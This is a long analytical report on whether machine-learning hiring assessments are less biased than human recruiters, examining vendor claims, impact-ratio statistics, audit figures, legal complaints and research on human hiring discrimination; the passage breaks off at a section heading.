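# Do machine-learning hiring assessments reduce bias compared with human judgement? Vendors' claims and the evidence

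## What are these assessments, and how is bias measured?

Automated hiring assessments are computer programs that score or rank job applicants, usually to help an employer decide whom to interview. To build a machine-learning version, a developer gathers data on earlier candidates or current employees, gives each person a label that stands for quality, and fits a statistical model that predicts the label from what the person said, wrote or did. The model then scores new applicants. Companies that sell these tools often say that they are less biased than human recruiters and interviewers. Anyone testing that claim has to choose a measure of bias and a human baseline, which is the human procedure the tool is compared with.

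*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (cutting the pool down), interviewing and final selection. Most automated assessments are used for screening, where employers have many candidates to assess. The average job posting draws more than 100, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field.

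### Kinds of tool

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues read the websites of 18 vendors of screening assessments and recorded what each sold. Eleven offered questionnaires, six analysed video interviews and six used games, with some offering more than one format.

The video tools typically score an asynchronous interview, in which candidates record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Software can use the words, the voice (pitch, tone, pace) and the image (facial expression, gaze), and developers differ on how much of this to include. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, describe models from the vendor HireVue that score only the transcript. The team, all but one of them HireVue staff, left out facial data partly because some image-based models work less well on people with darker skin, and partly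 because applicants may dislike software judging their expressions.

Résumé screeners extract information such as skills and work history from a CV and score it against a job description, often producing a ranked list. Game-based assessments record how a candidate plays a series of short computer games. The vendor pymetrics built 16 such games to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. Some game-based models score the candidate on named competencies, while others measure how closely the candidate resembles people the employer already values.

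Newer tools score answers with a large language model, a general text system already trained on vast amounts of writing. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 participants wrote answers to 12 open-ended questions, and a language model scored the answers for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking on an 11-point scale. The scores correlated substantially with one another, so it is unclear how far they measure four separate qualities rather than one general impression of the answer. A tool of this kind may need only written scoring instructions and no training data from the employer, but the model still has whatever associations it acquired in its general training.

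### How a scoring model is made

Liff and colleagues built their interview models from the answers of real job applicants. Software transcribes each recording and converts the transcript into numbers. The crudest method counts how often each word occurs, so it treats "hard" the same way in "hard surface" and "hard problem". In newer methods, the numbers for each word depend on the words around it. Trained human evaluators rated the answers on competencies such as problem solving, and the developers then fitted models to predict these ratings, called the training target, from the transcript numbers.

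Pymetrics instead trained its models on data from current employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the positive examples came from the game play of at least 50 people who already held the job, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 turned the score into "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants, and hiring managers were unlikely to consider the rest. Some clients preferred a separate "highly recommend" band or five tiers, so the same kind of score could lead to different decisions. Such a model predicts how closely an applicant resembles current staff, which may or may not be related to how well the applicant would do the job.

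Other targets come from personnel records. Eight of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues examined built assessments on data about a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales figures or time spent with the company. These records cover only people who were hired, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

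Developers commonly leave race and sex out of the inputs. This does not stop a group gap in the target from reaching the scores, and a small invented case shows why. Suppose that interviewers rate members of group B 0.4 points too low on a five-point scale, and that a developer trains a model on those ratings without recording anyone's group. The model still has word choice, hobbies or accent to work with, and some of these differ between the groups. A model that fits the ratings as closely as possible will predict, for each applicant, the average rating of people with the same features:

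predicted rating = average true quality of people with these features − 0.4 × share of them who belong to group B

An applicant whose features indicate an 80% chance of being in group B therefore loses 0.32 points, and one whose features indicate a 20% chance loses 0.08, whichever group each actually belongs to. If the features fully revealed group membership, the scores would reproduce the full 0.4-point bias. If they carried no information about it, everyone would lose the same amount and the interviewers' bias would add nothing to the gap between the groups.

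Real inputs lie somewhere in between. Fabris and colleagues list voice timbre and physical appearance as stand-ins for gender, and names and spoken languages as stand-ins for some migration backgrounds. They also describe several ways the target itself can come to differ between groups. Supervisors may underrate women and Black employees. Workers who are harassed on the job tend to leave sooner, so a model that predicts long tenure will give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. A gap in the target may also reflect a real difference between groups in the outcome, and the fitting procedure treats such a gap the same way as one caused by error. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the human ratings used in their own method will reappear in the model, so they first train their raters extensively.

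Vendors can fairly reply that subjective evaluations, skewed samples of past hires and a preference for "fit" also affect ordinary human hiring, perhaps more so, as Raghavan and colleagues note. Showing that bias can enter a model does not establish whether the model is more or less biased than a recruiter.

### Measuring gaps in scores and in selection

Researchers usually measure the gap between two groups' scores with the subgroup difference, d, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If one group averages 70 points and another 67.7 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.23. Because d has no units, researchers can compare the gap on a game with the gap on an interview.

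Bias in the decisions applicants face can be measured by comparing groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool or the employer recommends, shortlists or hires. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer shortlists 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6.

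US practice sets a threshold at 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted jointly with three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978). Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever its cause or intent. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

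Statistical significance here means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Bommasani and colleagues treat a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and a standard test of two proportions also gives a z of at least 1.96:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups' true rates were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty.

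An example in New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools, published online by American Legal Publishing, shows the reason for such a test. In one row of the example's table, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

Under the Guidelines, an employer may defend a procedure that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job, though the employer should also look for alternatives that work about as well with less impact. Agencies usually look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If the process as a whole has no adverse impact, they do not ordinarily pursue a single component, such as one automated screen.

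The standing of the Guidelines is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of 9 June, calls them unconstitutional. It argues that they attach liability to unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions by race. It also notes that the Guidelines were still in effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review gave the official timetable as final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027, with no final rule yet issued. A lawyer interviewed about the opinion by SHRM, the association of human-resources managers, pointed out that private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact. Vendors also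 use the 0.8 threshold as a yardstick. Every vendor in the 2019 sample that made a concrete claim about removing bias framed it in terms of equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule.

### The same test at different cut-offs

An impact ratio depends on the cut-off as well as the test. If two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal spread, with d = 0.23, the gap between them is small by the standards of testing and the two curves overlap almost entirely.

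| Share of higher-scoring group that passes | Share of lower-scoring group that passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.2% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40.9% | 0.82 |
| 25% | 18.3% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.53 |

The same test, given to the same applicants, can satisfy or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the cut-off. It satisfies the rule when the cut-off passes half of the higher-scoring group, but clearly fails when the cut-off passes only the top tenth. The ratio of the two groups' pass rates crosses 0.8 when the cut-off admits about 44% of the higher-scoring group. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out very fast far into its upper tail, so a small downward shift of the whole curve removes a large fraction of the people above a high cut-off.

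The choice between a ratio and a difference also matters. When the cut-off moves from the top half to the top tenth, the difference in selection rates shrinks from 9.1 percentage points to 3.5, but the ratio gets worse. Fabris and colleagues warn that difference measures can miss large disparities when few people are selected.

Statistical significance also depends on sample size. With 500 applicants in each group, z is about 2.9 at the top-half cutoff and just under 2.0 at the top-tenth cutoff, so both gaps are statistically significant, including the one that satisfies the 0.8 threshold. With 100 in each group, neither gap is significant, so an auditor who required significance would not flag a ratio of 0.65.

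New York City's audit rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, fixes the cut-off in advance for tools that give scores. It defines a category's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and the impact ratio compares these rates. If the two groups in the example are equal in size, the ratio is about 0.83. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would still report 0.83, although the ratio for its actual selections is about 0.65. Fabris and colleagues therefore recommend measuring bias at a single cut-off only when the tool's users will keep to it, and otherwise using measures that average over many cut-offs.

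### Validity and predictive bias

None of the figures so far measures validity, which is how well scores predict an outcome such as job performance. Validity is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence of validity. A criterion-related study correlates scores with job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job. Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 between their interview scores and performance measures across five organisations, so the scores account for about 6% of the variation in performance.

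Predictive bias occurs when the same score predicts different performance for members of different groups. Raghavan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection encourage testers to look for predictive bias and explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes.

A score gap can exist without predictive bias. Suppose two groups' average scores on a test differ by d = 0.23, the test has a validity of 0.24 within each group, and people with equal scores perform equally well whichever group they come from. The groups' average performance will then differ by 0.24 × 0.23, or about 0.055 standard deviations. At a strict cut-off, the impact ratio still falls well below 0.8. If the groups instead performed equally well on average, the same score gap would involve predictive bias, because members of the lower-scoring group would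 outperform others with the same score by about 0.055 standard deviations. Critics of traditional tests have long alleged something similar, that minority candidates score lower but do similar work once hired.

Predictive bias can also exist without a score gap. Two groups could have identical score distributions, and so an impact ratio of 1.0 at every cut-off, while scores correlate 0.3 with performance in one group and not at all in the other. Selecting by score would then tend to pick better workers from the first group but do no better than chance in the second. A developer who adjusts scores to remove a gap can also create predictive bias if the gap reflected a real difference in performance.

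Tests for predictive bias inherit any fault in the performance measure. If supervisors underrate a group and an assessment underrates it to the same degree, the assessment will look unbiased.

### Three meanings of "less biased"

A vendor, a recruiter and a psychologist can each call a tool less biased than a person and mean different things.

The claim that a tool reduces bias most commonly means that it produces smaller score gaps between groups, or impact ratios closer to 1, than human judges do. Fabris and colleagues call these measures outcome fairness. Checking them requires only scores or decisions and a record of each candidate's group. Outcome fairness is weak as a sole standard because random selection would satisfy it perfectly despite having zero validity.

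"Less biased" can also mean that irrelevant signals don't affect the score. A name-swap test checks this directly by changing only a demographic signal in an application and seeing whether the score changes. The equivalent for human judgement is the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the applicant's name. A tool can pass a name-swap test and still produce a wide score gap, since the name is only one of many features that differ between groups. Fabris and colleagues describe a more demanding check under the heading of process fairness. It trains a second model to guess applicants' group from the inputs and measures how often the guesses are right. If the inputs reveal the group, they can still introduce bias, even if no single signal moves the score by much.

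The remaining meaning is equally accurate prediction for each group. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size, because a tool can have the same average error for two groups while overrating one and underrating the other. This meaning is closest to the psychologists' concern with predictive bias. It is also the hardest to check, because performance data arrive long after the hiring decision and cover only the people hired. Vendors have also published little of what they hold. Most of the 18 websites that Raghavan and colleagues searched did not make clear whether the company had validated its models.

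## What do vendors claim, and on what evidence?

Vendors rarely say which of these meanings they intend, but their wording often shows it. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, called its tools "fair and unbiased" when it introduced BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit for New York City's law. Whippy, which sells an AI recruiter, advertises a numerical fairness score. Tribepad promises fairer hiring, and Findem tells customers that AI does better than people. Paul's Job's *The Myth of the Objective Recruiter* makes the same comparison in its subtitle. The consultancy Aon sells personality tests, games and scored video interviews, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) collected dozens of Aon's marketing statements in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024).

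| Vendor | Claim | Likely meaning | Human baseline in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, 2019, quoted by Raghavan and colleagues | "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" | Similar outcomes for groups | None |
| Harver, introducing the BABL AI audit | "our tools are fair and unbiased" | Similar outcomes | None |
| Whippy | "fairness score of 0.98 out of 1.0" | Similar outcomes | None |
| Aon, quoted by the ACLU | "no adverse impact" | Similar outcomes | None |
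| Aon, quoted by the ACLU | "there is no possibility of bias" | No effect of irrelevant signals | Supervisors, by implication |
| Tribepad | "fairer as well as faster" | Unclear | None |
| Findem | "AI systems outperform humans" | Similar outcomes | A score drawn from studies of human bias |
| Paul's Job | "AI Hires More Fairly Than Humans" | No effect of irrelevant signals | Employers in a correspondence study |

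Most of the claims in the table are about outcomes. Aon instead bases its claim of "no possibility of bias", made in a guide for candidates, on the fact that an online test needs no supervisor. Removing the examiner keeps one person's prejudices out of the scoring, but the test's content can still favour one group. None of the vendors in the table promises equally accurate prediction for each group. HireVue's "highly valid" comes closest, but it doesn't mention groups.

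Only Findem and Paul's Job name a human baseline with data behind it. Paul's Job cites a correspondence study of employers in Boston and Chicago by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The study is good evidence about employers, but it doesn't measure how the vendor's own tool treats anyone. Aon similarly warns in a blog post that "we bring our biases to the table" when hiring, then calls its own assessments "objective". Fortune (2026) reports that Pymetrics long marketed its games as more objective than résumé screening. In each case, the vendor offers evidence or common knowledge about human bias but only makes assertions about its own tool.

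### What vendors disclosed in 2019

The survey by Raghavan and colleagues, posted in 2019 and published in 2020, is still the most systematic record of such claims, though it is now dated. The team started with 322 recruiting companies, most of them from a list of the best-funded start-ups. They excluded companies that had no English website, did not assess candidates at the screening stage or had no obvious predictive technology, and a few that gave too little information. For the remaining 18, they followed every internal link on the company's website, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. They did not ask for sales demonstrations, so their results describe what an outsider could find in April 2019, and vendors may have done more in private.

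Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, though some said only that people are biased. Seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own product, and three of those (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule. Vendors disclosed less about validity. The researchers recorded no information for 13 vendors, only a claim of validation for two, some description for one and a small case study for pymetrics. Good&Co was the exception. It published several validation studies of its questionnaire and a detailed audit of how scores differed between demographic groups, but gave no comparable evidence for the algorithm that turned those scores into a recommendation on "culture fit".

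Vendors who made concrete claims meant one of two things by "unbiased". Some said that their assessment was unbiased to begin with, because it measured traits on which groups score alike. Koru, which scored candidates on seven traits such as "grit", said that its test had shown no bias against women or minority respondents "in all panels since 2015". Others built a model, tested it for adverse impact, altered the model or its data if they found any, and tested again before release. HireVue and pymetrics said that they removed or gave less weight to inputs that correlated strongly with a protected characteristic. Knockri offered an explanation instead of a test, saying that its AI was unbiased because its database contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate.

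Vendors tested their tools against the 0.8 threshold and did not compare them with recruiters. A tool can pass with an impact ratio of 0.82 and still be a step backwards for an employer whose recruiters had been achieving 0.9, or fail at 0.75 and still improve on recruiters at 0.6. A tool that is "de-biased" in the 2019 sense may or may not be less biased than the people it replaces.

Raghavan and colleagues suggest that vendors chose this yardstick because of their clients' legal position. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has adverse impact, so a vendor who keeps the ratio above 0.8 spares the client that work. Doing nothing also carries a legal risk, because once a developer can easily shrink a gap, a plaintiff can argue that any remaining gap was avoidable. More recently, researchers at King's Business School found the same tendency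 to treat fairness concerns as risks in interviews with 41 technology experts, personnel managers, AI companies and advisers. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) warns that employers may be mistaking risk management for fairness.

### What they have disclosed since

Vendors now disclose more, partly because New York City's law led them to commission and publish audits. HireVue's researchers have also published validity and subgroup figures in journal articles. An audit of the recruiting-software company iCIMS, for example, breaks down the results by sex and race together, with a margin of error for each group. Among the larger groups, the tool selected 65.9% of 10,000 white women and 58.7% of 4,470 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.89.

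Almost no vendor offered figures like these in 2019, but they still describe only the tool. New York's rules require comparing one group's rate with another's under the same tool, so a vendor can comply fully without collecting any data on recruiters. The results also depend on which applicants are included. Pymetrics found no legally significant disparities when it pooled applicants across all employers and positions, a method that Bommasani and colleagues have since challenged.

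### The Warden AI figures

The comparison with human recruiters that vendors now repeat most comes from *State of AI Bias in Talent Acquisition 2025*, released in June 2025 by Warden AI, which audits hiring software. According to eCommerceNews Australia's *AI hiring tools judged fairer than humans, boosting diversity* (2025), AI systems had an average "fairness score" of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for human recruiters, and treated women up to 39% more fairly and candidates from racial minorities up to 45% more fairly. The Global Recruiter's *AI in hiring out-performs humans in fairness* covered the findings for the recruitment trade, and vendors that had contributed to the report, including Findem, shared them with their customers.

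The fairness score works like an impact ratio, so 1 would mean equal selection rates. The percentages are relative, since 0.94 is 40% larger than 0.67. A tool scoring 0.94 would be "45% fairer" than recruiters whose ratio was about 0.65. The meaning of "up to" is less clear. Warden AI's summary applies the 45% to "some cases", while its chief executive, Jeff Pole, spoke of an average difference in a podcast interview (Sowash (2025), in *Bias*). Since the overall advantage of 40% lies between 39% and 45%, those two figures look more like averages for sex and for race than extremes.

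Pole explained in the interview how Warden AI produced the two scores. For the AI score, the company combined audits of its own customers with audits it found online, for a total of more than 150 audits and over a million test samples, according to the report. For the human score, it converted the results of academic and industry studies of human bias into "comparable fairness metrics" and blended them into one benchmark. Pole said the comparison covers the same uses, such as CV screening. But the recruiters in those studies and the tools in the audits did not assess the same candidates for the same jobs, so a difference between the two scores may reflect the candidates, the jobs or the employers.

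The conversion could also account for part of the gap. Suppose recruiters in a correspondence study call back 10% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.7% of equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67. If the recruiters' underlying ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, those callback rates correspond to a subgroup difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. New York's rules for scoring tools compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. By that measure, with groups of equal size, the same recruiter ratings give a ratio of about 0.84. The difference between the recruiters' ratio and that of a tool at 0.94 therefore falls from 0.27 to 0.10.

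Other differences could instead make the tool look worse than it is. For example, a correspondence study holds qualifications equal, whereas an audit of real applicants also picks up any differences in their experience and training. Warden AI's summary of its data sources doesn't identify the human studies or give the conversion formula, so readers can't work out the net effect. A name-swap test would be a better match for a correspondence study, but the 0.94 and the 0.67 come from the other measure. Warden AI has also run name-swap tests, and 95% of the audited models met its highest standard for consistency when names and similar details changed.

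The sample of tools is unlikely to be typical either, because it consists of products whose makers paid for an audit or published one, and a vendor with poor results has little reason to do either. Even among these tools, 15% fell below the fairness threshold for at least one group of candidates, and scores differed by up to 40% between vendors, so the average of 0.94 is a poor guide to any particular product. Pole added that his company tests the vendor's system on a limited range of candidates and jobs. It was only "starting to do" audits on an employer's actual applicants, for which there was less demand.

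Most of Warden AI's customers are vendors. Its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Warden AI*, lists among the benefits of an audit that it will "boost buyer confidence and win more deals, faster". Whippy's score of 0.98 and Tribepad's promise of fairer hiring are both based on Warden's certificates. The company's commercial interest does not make its figures wrong, and it published the failures along with the successes. The audits are reasonable evidence that many hiring tools select men and women, and members of different racial groups, at similar rates under test, but weak evidence for the size of any advantage over recruiters. Pole acknowledged in the interview that there "may be question marks" over the academic studies behind the human score, a caution that vendors can easily omit when they shorten the finding to a headline.

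### Fairness claims as deceptive advertising

In the United States, a false claim about fairness can be unlawful advertising even if no one proves discrimination. In May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate Aon for unfair and deceptive practices. The ACLU compared Aon's marketing with the company's technical documents for three products: a cognitive game called gridChallenge, a personality test called ADEPT-15, and vidAssess-AI, which scores video interviews using ADEPT-15's framework.

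The evidence on race concerns gridChallenge. In Aon's study, Asian, Black, Hispanic and multi-ethnic test-takers all scored lower on average than white test-takers, and the gap was largest for Black test-takers. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) records the same results. Adverse impact depends on the employer's cut-off as well as the score gap, so a vendor cannot promise "no adverse impact" unconditionally. Aon's marketing describes a client that used an assessment to screen out 62% of its applicants. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread and the cut-off passes 38% of the higher-scoring group, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations is enough to break the four-fifths rule.

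The argument about disability is more indirect. Aon says it designed ADEPT-15 to have "minimal" differences by disability status, among other characteristics. The test shows candidates pairs of statements and asks which they agree with more. One of the ACLU's clients, an autistic job applicant, remembered a statement about having difficulty telling how people feel from their faces. Clinicians' screening questionnaires for autism contain very similar items, and the ACLU lists several such parallels. It concludes that autistic people are likely to score lower on traits such as "awareness" and "liveliness". The test's content makes this plausible, but the ACLU has no scores from autistic test-takers to confirm it. It also found no indication that Aon had taken basic steps to check for such a difference. The public can now see less of the evidence, because Aon disabled the link to its technical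 documentation some time after the ACLU filed discrimination charges, and the complaint cites archived copies.

Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow "industry best practices" along with legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screenings and reviews. In those comments, Aon defended how it designs its tests and how employers use them, but did not defend the term "bias-free".

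The FTC is not known to have acted on the complaint in the two and a half years since. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dismissed a charge by Dustin Jones, who appears to be the ACLU's client, and gave him notice of his right to sue. In December 2025 he filed a related discrimination suit in Illinois, a proposed class action against Aon and MarketStar, the employer that had tested him. Jones's *Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) alleges that Aon's manuals show large racial gaps and that the company never studied the tests' effects on people with autism, depression or anxiety. No ruling on these allegations is known.

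In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate whether Criteria Corporation's products discriminate by disability, race and sex (ACLU, 2026). One of them, Emotify, asks candidates to match facial expressions to emotions. The complaint relies on discrimination law, including the ban on medical examinations before a job offer. Unlike the ACLU's earlier complaint, it does not allege deceptive advertising.

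## How large are group differences when people judge?

Some employers have a recruiter skim résumés, while others have trained interviewers score every answer on a fixed scale. Vendors often speak of human recruiters as if they all judged alike, but the gaps between groups vary widely from one procedure to another. Whether a tool looks fairer can therefore depend on which human procedure it is compared with.

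### Résumé screening

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran a correspondence study of 108 of the largest US companies. Starting in 2019, they sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level openings, with up to 125 openings per company, each in a different county. Most openings received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. The researchers assigned work histories, schools and other details at random, so neither group had better résumés on average. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

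Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But under US law, an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race affect the decision has treated people unequally even if the ratio satisfies that rule.

The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, which implies an average gap of about 5 percentage points at those companies and a little over 1 point at the rest. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. A tool that removed the effect of names would therefore help many more applicants at some companies than at others.

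Employers contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 percentage points lower than for younger applicants.

The study covers everything an employer does before first contact, which at some companies may include automated screening. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which outside provider's software ran a company's hiring website, so they think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. Companies that called applicants back from a central phone number had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that how a company organises recruitment matters. When an employer required a personality test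 or other assessment, the researchers supplied answers that would pass, so the results exclude any gap that such tests cause among real applicants.

Earlier experiments found larger gaps. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (2017), by Lincoln Quillian, Pager and others, pooled 24 field experiments conducted since 1989. On average, white applicants received 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos, so the callback rates for these groups were about 0.74 and 0.81 times the white rate. The study found no change in discrimination against African Americans over 25 years and modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. Accounting for applicants' education, occupation or local labour markets barely changed the result.

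Part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.92 arises because the same gap in points produces a lower ratio when employers contact fewer applicants. Kline and colleagues compare their gap of about 2 points with gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points in two other recent US studies. Employers in those studies contacted fewer applicants overall, and the ratios were about 0.85 and 0.81. Large companies may also discriminate less than small ones, as a Canadian experiment found.

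A baseline that measures only callbacks can understate the disadvantage that human decisions create over the whole hiring process. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018) found a larger racial gap in offers than in callbacks.

Warden AI published an average "fairness score" of 0.94 for automated tools. That is 40% higher than the company's own human score of 0.67, about 28% higher than the ratio of 0.74 from the pooled experiments, and only about 2% higher than the large employers' 0.92. These comparisons are rough, but the choice of baseline alone changes the apparent advantage from large to negligible. Bommasani and colleagues also use the large-employer data as a benchmark for pymetrics' models.

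### Interviews and traditional tests

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask and how to weigh the answers. In a structured interview, all candidates get the same job-related questions and the interviewer rates them on a fixed scale. In 1998, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth pooled 31 interview studies. On average, Black applicants scored 0.25 standard deviations below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.26 below, according to *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014). The gap was 0.32 in interviews with little structure and 0.23 in highly structured ones.

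*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which updates the team's 2022 comparison of selection methods, gives the same two figures, 0.32 and 0.23. They probably come from the same older studies, so this does not independently confirm them. The table shows the team's estimates for a range of methods. A positive gap means that white test-takers score higher on average. The validity figures are adjusted for measurement error in job performance and, where the team thought it appropriate, for earlier selection.

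| Procedure | Black–white gap (d) | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 0.31 (0.23 in studies from this century) |
| Work sample test | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | −0.07 | 0.21 |

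Cognitive tests have the widest gap between groups, more than twice that of an unstructured interview. Work sample tests have the second widest. Personality questionnaires have small gaps, ranging from −0.07 to 0.16 across the five broad traits psychologists usually measure. A vendor can therefore show that a new game has a smaller gap much more easily by comparing it with a traditional cognitive test than with an interview or a personality questionnaire.

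Structured interviews have a smaller gap between groups than unstructured ones and more than twice the average validity. An employer could therefore improve both by having its staff switch to structured interviews, without buying any software. However, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings.

More recent studies suggest that the gap in structured interviews may have disappeared. In a meta-analysis of interviews with some structure, Levashina and colleagues split the studies at 1996. In the 11 earlier studies, racial minorities scored 0.20 standard deviations below other applicants, and women scored 0.14 below men. In the later studies, minorities scored 0.01 above other applicants, and women scored 0.03 above men. Disabled applicants also scored higher, by 0.14, but that result came from three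 laboratory studies, in which the raters were typically students watching actors.

The later race estimate comes from only five studies. The later studies covered more than 121,000 people, but three field studies supplied nearly all of them. The team limited the weight of large studies so that they would not dominate the average, but five studies are too few to show what happens at employers in general. In the earlier studies, the gap was 0.28 in real interviews, whereas mock interviews slightly favoured minorities, which is a reason to distrust results from mock interviews.

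### How earlier screening hides part of the gap

Many of these estimates may be too small because employers often screen candidates before interviewing them. The people interviewed then vary less than the people who applied, which psychologists call range restriction. Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2001), in *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences*, used simulations to study how an initial screen distorts the group gap on the next measure.

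An invented example shows how this happens. An employer gives a cognitive test on which group B averages 0.79 standard deviations below group A, then interviews everyone who scores above group A's average. Half of group A passes, but only about 21% of group B. The screen therefore picks a more exceptional part of group B, because those who pass exceed their own group's average test score by 1.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in group A.

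If people who do well on the test also tend to do somewhat better in the interview, this extra selection raises group B's interview scores relative to group A's:

gap among those interviewed = gap among all applicants − r × (1.36 − 0.80)

Here r is the correlation between test and interview scores within each group. Suppose r is 0.3 and the interview gap would be 0.40 if everyone took part. The gap among those interviewed is then about 0.23. The screen also narrows the spread of interview scores slightly, so a researcher would report a d of about 0.24. The interviewers have not changed, but the employer has moved part of the group difference to an earlier stage, which a study of the interview does not measure.

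Roth, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2002), in *Corrections for Range Restriction in Structured Interview Ethnic Group Differences*, corrected for this effect in two forms of a behavioural interview, which asks candidates about things they have done. The corrected ethnic gaps were 0.36 and 0.56, compared with the usual estimate of 0.23 for structured interviews. The bias can therefore be large, but results from two versions of one type of interview can't be used to correct every other study.

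Whether the corrected or uncorrected figure is the right one depends on when the employer uses the interview. An automated video interview is often the first screen, so the fair comparison is with human interviews of all applicants, which the corrected figures match more closely. When an interview follows a test or résumé screen, the uncorrected figure describes the gap at that stage. A vendor's tool will look worse than it is if its scores for all applicants are compared with published human figures for only those who passed an earlier screen, while comparing its scores for screened candidates with the corrected human figures would make it look better than it is.

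Corrections can also be too large. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had overestimated the validity of many selection methods by applying large range-restriction corrections to studies in which little restriction had occurred. They recommend correcting a figure only when there is a sound basis for estimating the restriction. Their argument is about validity, but correcting a group gap also requires knowing how the employer screened the candidates. Some of the gaps in their table come from people who were not applicants, or from samples that the original studies did not describe clearly.

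### Which parts of structure matter

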